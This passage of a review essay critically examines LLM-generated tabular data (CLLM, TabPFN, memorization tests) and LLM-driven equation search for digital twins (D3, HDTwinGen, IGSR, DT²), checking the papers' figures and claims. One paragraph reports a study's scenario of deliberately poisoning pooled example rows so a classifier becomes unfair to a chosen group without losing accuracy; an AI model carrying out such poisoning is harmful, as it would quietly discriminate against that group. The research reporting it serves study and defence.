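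Both figures are averages over all rows, so the filter could be right about common patients and wrong about rare ones. A correct but unusual row also tends to disagree with its neighbors. The held-out classifier agreed with the labels of GPT-4's discarded rows more often than with those of the other generators. The paper attributes this to GPT-4 better capturing how labels depend on the other columns, but it also means the filter discarded more correct labels when the generator was good.

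The subgroup gains don't settle this question, because the paper reports them for GPT-4's raw output, before it introduces the filter. A separate simulation shows the filter correcting bias. The filter used 20 correctly labeled rows to screen 1,000 synthetic rows with wrong labels in certain regions, and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 91.3%. But accuracy was 90.0% with the 20 rows alone, and the simulation assumes that they are representative. The paper doesn't test the opposite case, in which the LLM is right about a group that the real rows miss.

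The researchers found that training the filter on the real and synthetic rows together made it nearly useless, although it would cover more kinds of patients. The 1,000 synthetic rows far outnumber the 20 real ones, so the classifier learns the errors it is supposed to catch. On the Adult dataset, filtering this way gave an AUC of 43.59.

### Bias in the example rows

A small sample can also be skewed, and an LLM tends to reproduce the skew. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four open models and CLLM's prompt structure, but without its filter. As the share of Black people in the example rows increased, their share in the generated rows rose roughly linearly. The models also copied relationships between columns. When more of the women in the examples had high incomes, more of the women in the generated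 rows did too, while the figure for men stayed near 50%.

The effect grew with the number of examples. With the Covid data, by contrast, more examples helped by leading GPT-4 to include very old patients with several illnesses. Extra examples make the output more like the sample, which helps only if the sample is representative. CLLM's filter is unlikely to correct this kind of skew, because its classifier is trained on the same rows.

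Recasens and colleagues also considered deliberate manipulation. If several hospitals pool their example rows, one contributor could add plausible but biased records and make the resulting classifier unfair to a chosen group without lowering its overall accuracy. Changes to the prompt reduced the problem, but none eliminated it on every measure of fairness.

### Memorized tables and a rival without text

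TabPFN, a neural network trained on many artificial tables, brings prior knowledge to a small table in a different way. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) explains that it learns a new table from examples without further training, and that it can generate rows as well as predict labels. Because its training tables were artificial, it has no knowledge of kidneys or Covid, but it also can't have memorized a public dataset.

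Seedat and colleagues compared CLLM with the original TabPFN, used as a classifier. CLLM did better on six of the seven datasets at every sample size, with Adult again the exception. On Covid with 20 rows, CLLM scored 73.87 and TabPFN 66.31. Surprisingly, TabPFN did worse on all seven datasets than the average of four ordinary classifiers trained on the same 20 rows.

Newer papers on generating tables with LLMs, such as *Team, Then Trim* (2026), include CLLM among their baselines. In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared CLLM, running on GPT-3.5, with a later version of TabPFN used as a generator. They first checked which datasets the LLM had memorized by asking it to name the columns from sample rows or to write out the beginning of the file. GPT-3.5 recovered 87% of the column names in Adult, a quarter of those in Heart, a public table on heart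 disease, and none in the other four datasets.

The paper's main results cover five sample sizes, from 30 to 500 rows, and differ between the same two groups of datasets. On Adult and Heart, CLLM's data were more useful than TabPFN's at all five sizes. On the other four datasets, TabPFN did better in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The paper's own method, which adds rules from decision trees to the prompt and extends CLLM's filter, had an average rank of 2.3 across all datasets and sizes, ahead of TabPFN at 3.4 and CLLM at 4.5.

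This is the best evidence so far that memorization inflates scores for LLM-made tables, but it covers only two datasets, and LLMs also have plenty of general knowledge about their subjects, income and heart disease. With 30 rows, CLLM's filtered data for Adult came within a point of the best method. This supports the suspicion that the prompt or the coding of the data caused its failure in the original study.

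The same doubt applies to a result in *Generative adversarial networks vs large language models* (Barr, Rozman and Guo, 2025). Without being shown any rows, GPT-4o matched the averages and correlations of three public datasets better than a trained generator did. One of the three was Iris, a table of flower measurements reprinted in many textbooks.

*Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* (2026) also reports strong results for TabPFN, whose rows resembled the real data more closely than those of five other generators, with training sets of up to 500 rows. Neither that result nor the one from Jiang and colleagues shows how TabPFN would compare with a stronger LLM on private medical records, where CLLM did best. GPT-3.5 was a weaker generator than GPT-4 in the original study, scoring 71.41 on Covid with 20 rows after filtering, compared with 73.87 for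 GPT-4.

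## D3 and HDTwinGen: writing equations for systems that change over time

A doctor choosing a treatment for a lung tumor wants to know how its size would change under each option. An ordinary differential equation (ODE) gives the rate at which a quantity changes, and a computer can add up those changes step by step to predict its future course. The simulator behind three of HDTwinGen's six test datasets uses this equation for the tumor's volume *x*:

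$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\left(\rho\log\frac{K}{x}-\beta_c C-(\alpha_r d+\beta_r d^2)\right)x$$

The first term makes the tumor grow, more slowly as it approaches a maximum size *K*. The second shrinks it in proportion to the concentration *C* of a chemotherapy drug, and the third shrinks it by an amount that depends on the radiation dose *d*. With the simulator's constants, a drug concentration of 5 mg/m³ shrinks the tumor at a rate of 14% a day, and a radiation dose of 2 gray shrinks it at about 10% a day. A second equation removes half of the drug each day.

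Equations like these form a mechanistic model, whose terms stand for real processes. A specialist can check each term, or change one without changing the others, but the model leaves out any process its designers didn't know about. A neural network can be trained without a theory of tumors, but it needs more data and often fails under conditions unlike those in its training set. A digital twin is a simulator of a particular system, and a hybrid digital twin adds a neural network to a mechanistic model. In HDTwinGen, the predicted rate of change is the rate from the equations plus a correction from the network.

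### The search

D3 and HDTwinGen share most of their design. The user describes the system, lists its variables with their units and ranges, and supplies a code template. GPT-4 completes the template, an optimizer fits the constants, and the program keeps a list of the 16 models with the lowest error on separate validation data. In a second call, GPT-4 reads this list and suggests changes for the next draft. The prompt instructs GPT-4 to start with equations alone and to add a neural network only when the equations stop improving.

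Holt and colleagues express this as a two-level optimization:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\,L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta,\omega^*(\theta)\big),\qquad \omega^*(\theta)=\arg\min_{\omega}\,L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\omega)$$

Here θ is the structure of the model, ω its constants, and *L* the error on the validation or training data. The inner problem is routine because an optimizer can adjust constants in small steps. Structures can't be adjusted this way, so the LLM handles the outer problem. The search ran for 20 rounds with a list that holds 16 models, so it discarded at most four. Most of the progress must therefore come from GPT-4 reading the earlier attempts and their errors, not from eliminating weak candidates.

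In the published log of a run on plankton data, the fitted growth rate of the algae came out negative, which would mean that algae die off even without predators. The second GPT-4 call flagged this and recommended forcing the rate to be positive. In the log of a run on treated tumors, the first model had a validation error of 4.41. Adding a term for the combined effect of the two treatments helped lower the error to 2.90. A neural network and other changes helped lower it to 1.25, and further revisions brought it to 0.07 by round 12.

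Despite that low error, the search did not find the true equations. In the final tumor model, the drug's effect levels off at high concentrations, and the body removes the drug in proportion to its concentration raised to the power of 1.5. In the simulator, both the effect and the rate of removal are proportional to the concentration. The neural network presumably corrects for these mistakes, but someone reading the equations would learn false things about the drug.

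### Which measurement to take next

D3 also decides whether to collect a new variable, such as each patient's age. A measurement *h* is worth taking if it reduces the validation error by more than its cost:

$$V(h)=L_{\text{without }h}-L_{\text{with }h}-\text{cost}(h)$$

The D3 paper by Holt and colleagues prints the two errors in the opposite order, which would give a useful measurement a negative value, but the text makes the intended order clear. The error with *h* is unknown until someone measures *h*, so GPT-4 estimates the improvement from the variable's name and description, any summary statistics, and the results of earlier additions.

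To test this, the researchers started D3 with only tumor volume and drug concentration and offered it 22 more variables. Two of these, the chemotherapy and radiotherapy doses, affected the tumor, while the other 20 were random noise with names like "blood_type". D3 reached a low error faster than a version that picked variables at random or one that added none. In one log, GPT-4 ranked the two doses first, but this was easy because the prompt's title mentioned both treatments. In the run the paper illustrates, D3 also acquired "genetic_markers", a noise variable, and built a genetic effect into its model. Every variable cost the same and the budget was unlimited, so the experiment did not test whether D3 can weigh a variable's benefit against its cost.

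### How well HDTwinGen predicts

GPT-4's first draft of a model for tumors treated with both chemotherapy and radiotherapy had a mean squared error of about 5,810 with the constants it guessed. Fitting the constants reduced the error to 6.08, and the full search reduced it to 0.131. A standard tumor model selected by a human expert had an error of 6.39 after fitting, about the same as GPT-4's fitted first draft, so nearly all of the improvement over the standard model came from the later rounds.

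The table compares HDTwinGen with a transformer (the type of neural network behind LLMs) trained separately on each dataset, which was its closest competitor on most of them. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over ten runs.

| Dataset | First draft, fitted | Transformer | HDTwinGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor, untreated | 216 | 7.48 ± 1.06 | 4.41 ± 8.07 |
| Tumor, chemotherapy | 31.2 | 0.348 ± 0.062 | 0.089 ± 0.045 |
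| Tumor, both treatments | 6.08 | 0.216 ± 0.035 | 0.131 ± 0.198 |
| Hares and lynxes | 353 | 716 ± 43 | 291 ± 30 |
| Plankton | 0.0132 | 0.000037 ± 0.000018 | 0.0000025 ± 0.0000022 |
| Covid-19 | 7.88 | 0.309 ± 0.222 | 1.72 ± 2.28 |

The transformer had a lower error than HDTwinGen on Covid-19, although the paper claims HDTwinGen had the lowest error on every dataset. HDTwinGen has a clear lead on the datasets for plankton, hares and lynxes, and tumors treated with chemotherapy alone. For tumors given both treatments, its lead is smaller than the uncertainty.

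The hybrid's accuracy depends on both its neural part and the choice of LLM. When the researchers allowed only equations, the error on tumors with both treatments rose from 0.131 to 2.42. When they used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, it rose to 46.4.

The best evidence for including equations comes from a test outside the training range. Holt and colleagues trained each method on tumors that started below 574 cm³ and tested it on tumors that started above 804 cm³, after checking that the two sets of volumes did not overlap. HDTwinGen's error rose about tenfold, from 0.0087 to 0.085, while the transformer's rose from 0.026 to about 11,900. Equations still apply to tumors larger than any in the training data, but a transformer has learned nothing about that range. However, large tumors in this simulator follow the same law as small ones, which may not be true of real tumors.

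Readable models are also easier to edit. For Covid-19, HDTwinGen wrote a standard epidemic model, in which people move from susceptible to exposed, infected and recovered, and added a neural correction. The researchers then simulated a lockdown that cut contact between people by about 75%, and described it to GPT-4 in words, without giving it any data from the lockdown. GPT-4 lowered the model's contact rate, a named constant, by about 70%, and the predictions followed the new course of the epidemic. The other methods would have needed new data. This was only one example, and an epidemiologist could have made the same edit by hand.

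The paper also compares HDTwinGen with two software engineers who received the same prompts. The engineers took 148 minutes to produce 15 models, and HDTwinGen took 46 minutes. The engineers were not specialists in tumor growth, so this is weak evidence of how HDTwinGen compares with a scientist. Their best model's reported error, 2.209, is identical to that of a tuned neural network in the same table, which may be a copying mistake.

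### The warfarin equation

Pharmacokinetics is the study of how a drug's concentration in the body changes over time. D3's main case study in this field uses data from a trial of the anticoagulant warfarin. The paper's text counts 33 patients and its appendix 32. Each took a single dose, and the dataset has 251 measurements of the drug in their blood over the next five days. The equation that Holt and colleagues take as the standard is

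$$\frac{dC}{dt}=k_aD-k_eC,\qquad k_e=k_{\text{base}}+k_{\text{age}}A+k_{\text{sex}}S$$

Here *C* is the concentration, *D* the dose, *A* the patient's age and *S* the patient's sex (1 for men, 0 for women). The drug enters the blood in proportion to the dose and leaves in proportion to its concentration, at a rate that depends on age and sex. D3's best equation without a neural network is

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=\sqrt{D}-k_{\text{eff}}\,\frac{C}{K_m+C}$$

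$$k_{\text{eff}}=k_{\text{base}}+k_{\text{age}}a+k_{\text{sex}}s+k_{\text{decay}}C+k_{ds}Ds+k_{as}as+k_{ad}Da$$

where *a* and *s* are age and sex measured from their averages. The fraction *C*/(*K<sub>m</sub>* + *C*) comes from Michaelis–Menten kinetics, which describes enzymes that can process only so much of a drug at once. On its own, it would make elimination level off at high concentrations. The three terms at the end let the effects of dose, age and sex depend on one another.

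The square root makes the equation's units inconsistent. If the dose is in milligrams, √*D* is in square-root milligrams, which cannot equal a change in concentration. In the standard equation, *k<sub>a</sub>* converts the units, but D3's code has no fitted constant multiplying √*D*. A dose of 100 mg therefore contributes 10, while the same dose written as 0.1 g contributes about 0.32. A fitted constant would fix the units, but the equation would still imply that doubling the dose delivers only 41% more drug to the blood, and a single-dose trial is weak evidence for that.

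The new dose–sex and dose–age terms also look doubtful, because their fitted constants, 0.05 and 0.001, are exactly the values the optimizer started from. The constants probably never changed because each patient took the dose at time zero, when there was no warfarin in the blood. Both terms multiply the dose by a factor that is zero when the concentration is zero, so they never affected the predictions.

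The saturation is also odd, because the term *k*<sub>decay</sub>*C* keeps raising elimination as the concentration grows, which works against the leveling off. With the published constants and the dose terms at zero, the fraction of the drug that a 42-year-old man removes per unit of time falls from 0.19 at very low concentrations toward 0.15 at high ones, as expected with saturation. For a woman of the same age, it rises from 0.03 toward 0.15 instead. The paper gives no biological reason for this difference, and with so few patients it may be an artifact of the fit.

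### One good run and ten ordinary ones

D3's equation had a test error of 0.39, compared with 0.646 for the standard equation, and its best hybrid model reached 0.271. These figures are for the best models, but the averages over ten random seeds were much worse. The hybrids averaged 0.647 ± 0.167, about the same as the standard equation, and the models without a neural network averaged 19.6 ± 40.3.

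Errors cannot be negative, so if that interval is an ordinary 95% interval for ten runs, one run must have had an error of about 180, and the other nine must have averaged about 1.8. So even without the outlier, a typical run did worse than the standard equation.

Reporting the best run is reasonable if the aim is to find one good equation, since a scientist can run the search ten times and keep the best result. But it does not show how well a single run will do, and if the researchers chose the best run by its test error, the 0.39 is also too optimistic. The test set held only 15% of the data, so testing the equation on new patients would be a much better check.

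A recurrent neural network, which processes a series one step at a time, had an average error of 0.0495 on warfarin, far below any version of D3. The paper nevertheless describes D3 as consistently having the lowest error. D3 could still be preferable for understanding the drug, because it produces an equation that can be inspected and the network does not. However, several terms of that equation do not stand up to inspection, which weakens this advantage.

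Holt and colleagues asked three medical experts for comments and quoted the favorable parts in the main text. Eoin McKinney, a clinician, called the model significant, and the pharmacologist Jean-Baptiste Woillard called it promising and plausible. Richard Peck, a clinical pharmacologist, found it "reasonable and potentially superior". The full statements in the appendix are more cautious. McKinney noted that genes largely determine how quickly people clear warfarin, and that D3 had not suggested measuring them. Peck said he was neither a modeler nor an expert on warfarin models. He added that a better model might have little clinical use, because doctors adjust warfarin doses by testing how fast the blood clots, not by measuring the drug's concentration. He recommended trying a drug with more difficult pharmacokinetics and involving an expert in this kind of modeling. The paper's phrase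 "validated by expert pharmacometricians" is therefore too strong.

### Did GPT-4 already know the answers?

Most of the benchmarks come from published simulators or well-known datasets, so GPT-4 could have seen the equations in training. The tumor prompts make this problem worse because they open with almost the exact title of the 2017 paper that published the tumor equation. In one D3 log, GPT-4's first draft contained the simulator's growth and chemotherapy terms in the correct form. This growth law is common in cancer research, so GPT-4 may have known it from other sources. The HDTwinGen run described above had the same title in its prompt, but the search settled on a different growth law.

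HDTwinGen's main evidence that GPT-4 did more than recall a published equation comes from tests on five altered tumor equations. Its error stayed below 0.25 on three of them. Fitting the constants in GPT-4's first draft still left errors of 14.5, 1.82 and 3.07 on those three, so the search improved on the draft. But each altered equation keeps most of the published one, so GPT-4 could still have recalled that part, and the neural network could have fitted the rest. The results table also omits the transformer, the strongest competitor on the original tumor data.

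The failures on the other two tests, which added a wave in time, may be due to a missing time variable. The published template for the tumor task doesn't give the model one, and if the researchers reused that template here, no equation could have contained the wave. That would explain why every method in the comparison had an error above 54, and the two tests would not measure GPT-4's knowledge.

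Other researchers have tried removing the names. *LLM-ODE* (Ziaei Bideh and Gryak, 2026) used an LLM to improve equations for 91 systems with one to four variables. The prompts contain only earlier equations, written in symbols such as x_0 and x_1 and sorted from worst to best, with no description of the system. The LLM proposes three new equations each time, and an optimizer fits the constants. Across three open models, LLM-ODE found better trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity than genetic programming did, and found them faster. Genetic programming changes equations at random and keeps the better ones.

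So an LLM can help with the search even when it doesn't know what the variables mean. This is consistent with HDTwinGen's large loss of accuracy on the tumor task without variable names, because Ziaei Bideh and Gryak compared the LLM with random changes, while HDTwinGen's test compared it with the same LLM given more information. Removing names doesn't fully rule out memorization, since an LLM might recognize a famous equation from its shape.

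### What the lab changed next

The lab's later papers address several of these weaknesses, including the fact that an equation has a fixed set of variables. *Continuously Updating Digital Twins using Large Language Models* (Amad, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of cystic fibrosis, for which US regulators approved the drug ivacaftor in 2012. A twin built before then has no input for the drug, so adding it means redesigning the equations and retraining any neural network.

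Their method, CALM-DT, uses the LLM itself instead of equations to predict the patient's next state. The prompt contains descriptions of the variables, the patient's history and the records of similar patients. As the simulation moves forward, CALM-DT replaces those records with more relevant ones. It selects the records with a text-matching model that the researchers trained once, using examples of which records had helped the LLM predict accurately. To add a new drug, the user adds a description and some data to the prompt.

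Amad and colleagues report that CALM-DT predicts better than existing digital twins, but its flexibility leaves no equation to check, because the LLM makes the predictions directly. With D3, an optimizer fits an equation that a specialist can read before anyone uses it.

Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression (IGSR) keeps the equations and improves the feedback. D3 gives the LLM an overall error, which doesn't reveal which terms are useful. Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, build an equation as a weighted sum of terms and score each one:

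$$\Delta_j=L_{\text{val}}(w_j=0)-L_{\text{val}}$$

Term *j*'s score is the increase in validation error when its weight *w<sub>j</sub>* is set to zero and the other weights stay the same. A score like this would have been zero for the two warfarin terms that never affected D3's predictions. In each round, the LLM proposes about five terms, linear regression sets the weights, and the program keeps the six terms with the highest scores. A tree search explores several lines of revision at once, so it can recover from one bad choice.

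With this fixed form, IGSR by default fits only the weights, so it cannot adjust a constant inside a term, such as *K<sub>m</sub>* in the warfarin equation. The IGSR paper also tests a variant that can.

IGSR also produced the strongest evidence of discovery in this line of work. In genomic data, it found a relationship between DNA methylation (chemical tags on DNA) and the pausing of RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. Saveliev and colleagues then tested this hypothesis by treating and sequencing cells, and the results supported it. D3's warfarin equation was never tested this way, with new data collected to check a specific prediction.

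The third paper questions the training target. D3 and HDTwinGen fit their models to the next observation, but a doctor mainly needs to know which treatment is better. Suppose two treatments would leave tumors of 10 and 11 cm³. A twin that predicts 12 and 13 ranks the treatments correctly with a mean squared error of 4, while one that predicts 10.8 and 10.5 ranks them incorrectly even though its error is only about 0.45.

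Amad and van der Schaar (2026) prove in *DT²* that when a model is too simple to capture the system fully, minimizing the error at each step can make it rank treatments less accurately than it could. Their method first estimates from existing records how well each treatment policy would work, then trains the twin to rank pairs of policies in the same order. In a cancer case with five treatment strategies, the van der Schaar Lab reports much better rankings with almost no loss of accuracy in the simulation. But the rankings used for training are estimates, so if the records make a treatment look worse than it is, perhaps because doctors gave it to the sickest patients, the twin could learn the same mistake.
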